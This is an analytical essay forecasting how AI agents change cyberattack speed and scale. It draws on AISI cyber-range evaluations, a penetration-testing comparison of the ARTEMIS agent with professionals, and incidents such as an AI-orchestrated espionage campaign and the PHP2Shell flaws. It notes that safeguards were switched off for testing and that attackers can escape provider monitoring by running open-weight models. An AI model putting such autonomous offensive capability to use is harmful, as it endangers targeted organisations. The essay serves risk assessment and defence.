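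Lin and colleagues had ten professionals and several agents attack a real university network of about 8,000 machines, and compared up to ten hours of work from each. One version of ARTEMIS, an agent system that the researchers built, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, and got 18% of its findings wrong. The $18 an hour that the researchers advertise is for a cheaper version, which came seventh and got 45% of its findings wrong.

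ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people found. When given hints about four of them, it found each one at least once, so it had more trouble noticing where to look than carrying out the attack. Agents doing open-ended AI research have likewise been better at execution than judgment. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the study couldn't show whether the agents would have escaped notice.

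No public trial appears to have compared people's performance on security tasks with and without the strongest models of late 2026. The models in the RAND trial are more than a year old, and DeepSeek's Flash model was never among the strongest.

### Agents on simulated networks

Evidence on what agents can do alone is much more recent. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break through without human help.

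| Models tested | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to February 2026 | The Last Ones, a small company with weak defenses (32 steps) | Average steps rose from 1.7 (GPT-4o) to 9.8 (Claude Opus 4.6); the best run reached 22 |
| Spring 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system (7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
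| Late 2026 | Zero Energy, a company with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The averages in the first row come from runs limited to 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. AISI found that raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator.

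AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the Zero Energy range, unlike AISI's earlier ones, had no planted route for the models to find. The models formed and tested their own theories about the network and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run.

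These times can't be used to calculate a speedup over people, because AISI hasn't published a time for human experts on the same network. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares attacking a network with building one.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, so in effect they started as attackers who had already got in.

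The mistake matters because it removed part of the stage at which the lone agent failed in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access. AISI's ranges are therefore strong evidence about moving through a network but weak evidence about getting into one. But getting in may not be very hard. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

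AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from less than threefold to almost sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

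Those two models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI can no longer tell how long their time horizons are. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

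AISI's figure of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's data on software tasks. The two trends involve many of the same models and skills, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that agents get better at hacking as they get better at coding. A forecaster can more safely apply this trend to attacks than any estimate of how much time AI saves programmers.

### What real attacks show about speed

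In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group was probably working for the Chinese state. According to TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025), AI did 80% to 90% of the work, people stepped in only for critical decisions, and the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that outside security experts were skeptical.

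The campaign shows that attackers could automate most of an operation with the models of 2025. It doesn't show that they succeeded more often than they would have by hand, or reached any one victim sooner. The attackers also had to run their operation through Anthropic's service, where Anthropic could see it. Attackers can avoid that risk by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves.

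The flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, are a better test of speed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem. OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but people had found at least some of the bugs earlier, and AI helped show how dangerous they were.

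PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. Attackers had started trying to exploit the flaws on October 17, and mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Even so, SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation by October 26, although attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers. Whittaker concluded on October 30 that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

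Experts disagree about how serious the exploit was. Ferreira's November 4 headline describes it as ravaging servers, while in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether it had been a real emergency. The case does show that attackers can start within days of a flaw becoming known, and that many attempts don't necessarily mean many successful attacks. The precautions were also disruptive, since the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites.

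Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that nothing else in the attack required AI. Faster coding would have done little to shorten the months spent winning people's trust.

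Attacks that are more routine seem to be changing faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. Attackers were using freely available agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC says these agents work faster than people and cost little, but are noisy and exploit no new kinds of weakness. It gave no figures, and some of the rise may come from existing attackers changing tools.

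### How much one operator can gain

If AI does 80% of the labor in a campaign and the operator does the other 20%, the operator can run at most five times as many campaigns in the same hours (1/0.2). If AI does 90%, the limit is ten times as many. These limits follow from Amdahl's law, assuming the AI's work takes no time. Checking the AI's output would lower the gain.

The 80% to 90% figure in Anthropic's account may also include probing that nobody would have done by hand. In that case, the factor of five to ten is the uplift on new tasks, and the gain in value is probably smaller. If the percentage counts actions instead of hours of human work, it can't be converted into a speedup.

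Automation also doesn't shorten waiting. Suppose a campaign takes 100 hours of an operator's work and 60 days of waiting for people to reply, log in or make a mistake. At eight hours a day, the work takes 12.5 days, so the campaign lasts 72.5 days. If AI does 90% of the work, the campaign still lasts about 61 days, so it is only 1.18 times as fast. The operator can run ten times as many campaigns a year, and so attack many more victims, but only by keeping about 49 campaigns going at once instead of about six.

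The limit of five to ten applies to each operator, so total attacks could grow by more if AI brings in people who previously lacked the skill. The RAND trial is weak evidence of this because its estimated gains were larger for novices.

The limit disappears if agents need no operator, as on Zero Energy. At $168 a run, an agent that succeeded against only one real network in a hundred would cost about $17,000 per success, far less than a large ransom. The remaining limits would be the supply of weak targets, the risk of getting caught and the difficulty of moving stolen money.

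For now, safeguards keep many attackers from using the strongest models for cyberattacks. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks. AISI found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. If it is now under six months, attackers could have a freely available model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about May 2027.

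### What defenders gain, and how long they take

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in a month. A British government pilot found hundreds of possible problems in the government's own networks.

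But defenders are doing ordinary software work, so they still need the review and testing that attackers skip. Chismon points out that a faulty fix can cut off a company's remote access or break a business function, which is the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, so he thinks a person has to weigh each risky action and be accountable for it. Customers then have to install the fix, and the NCSC says that even state-backed attackers often exploit flaws that already have one.

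Suppose companies take 30 days to install a fix, and attackers need 14 days after its release to build a working exploit, so companies are exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, even if AI also helped the software's maker write the fix in an hour. To get back to 16 days, companies would have to install the fix within 17 days.

The NCSC's statements on who benefits more seem to conflict, but they are compatible if attackers benefit first. In September, Chismon wrote that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. In November, the agency's annual review said defenders would keep the structural advantage, because they control their own systems and can decide what counts as normal behavior on them. But the review also warned that defenders need investment and discipline to realize that advantage. The PHP case fits this account, because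 defenders narrowly got fixes out before any reported mass exploitation.

### Evidence that would settle the forecast

Official forecasts already assume a large effect. In November 2026, the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. It also thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much.

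The quickest useful test would be to rerun Zero Energy with a security team on duty. AISI said in May that it was adding active defenses to its ranges, and its next version of Zero Energy will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside. AISI should record how often the defenders notice the agent, how far it has got by then, and whether it can recover. Each run costs a few hundred dollars, so AISI could repeat the test many times, though the defenders' time would cost more.

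AISI should also have professional attackers face the same network and defenders, and give a current model to a randomly chosen subset of the attackers. Without a human comparison, nobody can tell how much of an agent's success comes from AI rather than a weak network. Yu and colleagues needed only 20 people per group because AI made such a large difference to who got inside. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 15% to 30% would take about 120 people per group.

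Forecasters also need data from real incidents. Security companies, insurers and government agencies could publish quarterly figures on attempted attacks, successful break-ins and losses. They could also report how long after a fix's release attackers first exploit the flaw, and how long companies take to install the fix. They should count all attacks, because a rise in AI-assisted ones could just mean attackers are switching tools.

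If attempts rise but successful break-ins don't, defenses are holding and faster coding has mostly produced more failed attempts. If break-ins rise but losses don't, attackers are struggling to profit from the access they gain. If attackers exploit flaws sooner after a fix is released, while users still install fixes slowly, a forecast of many more successful attacks would be well supported, regardless of the results of the coding trials.
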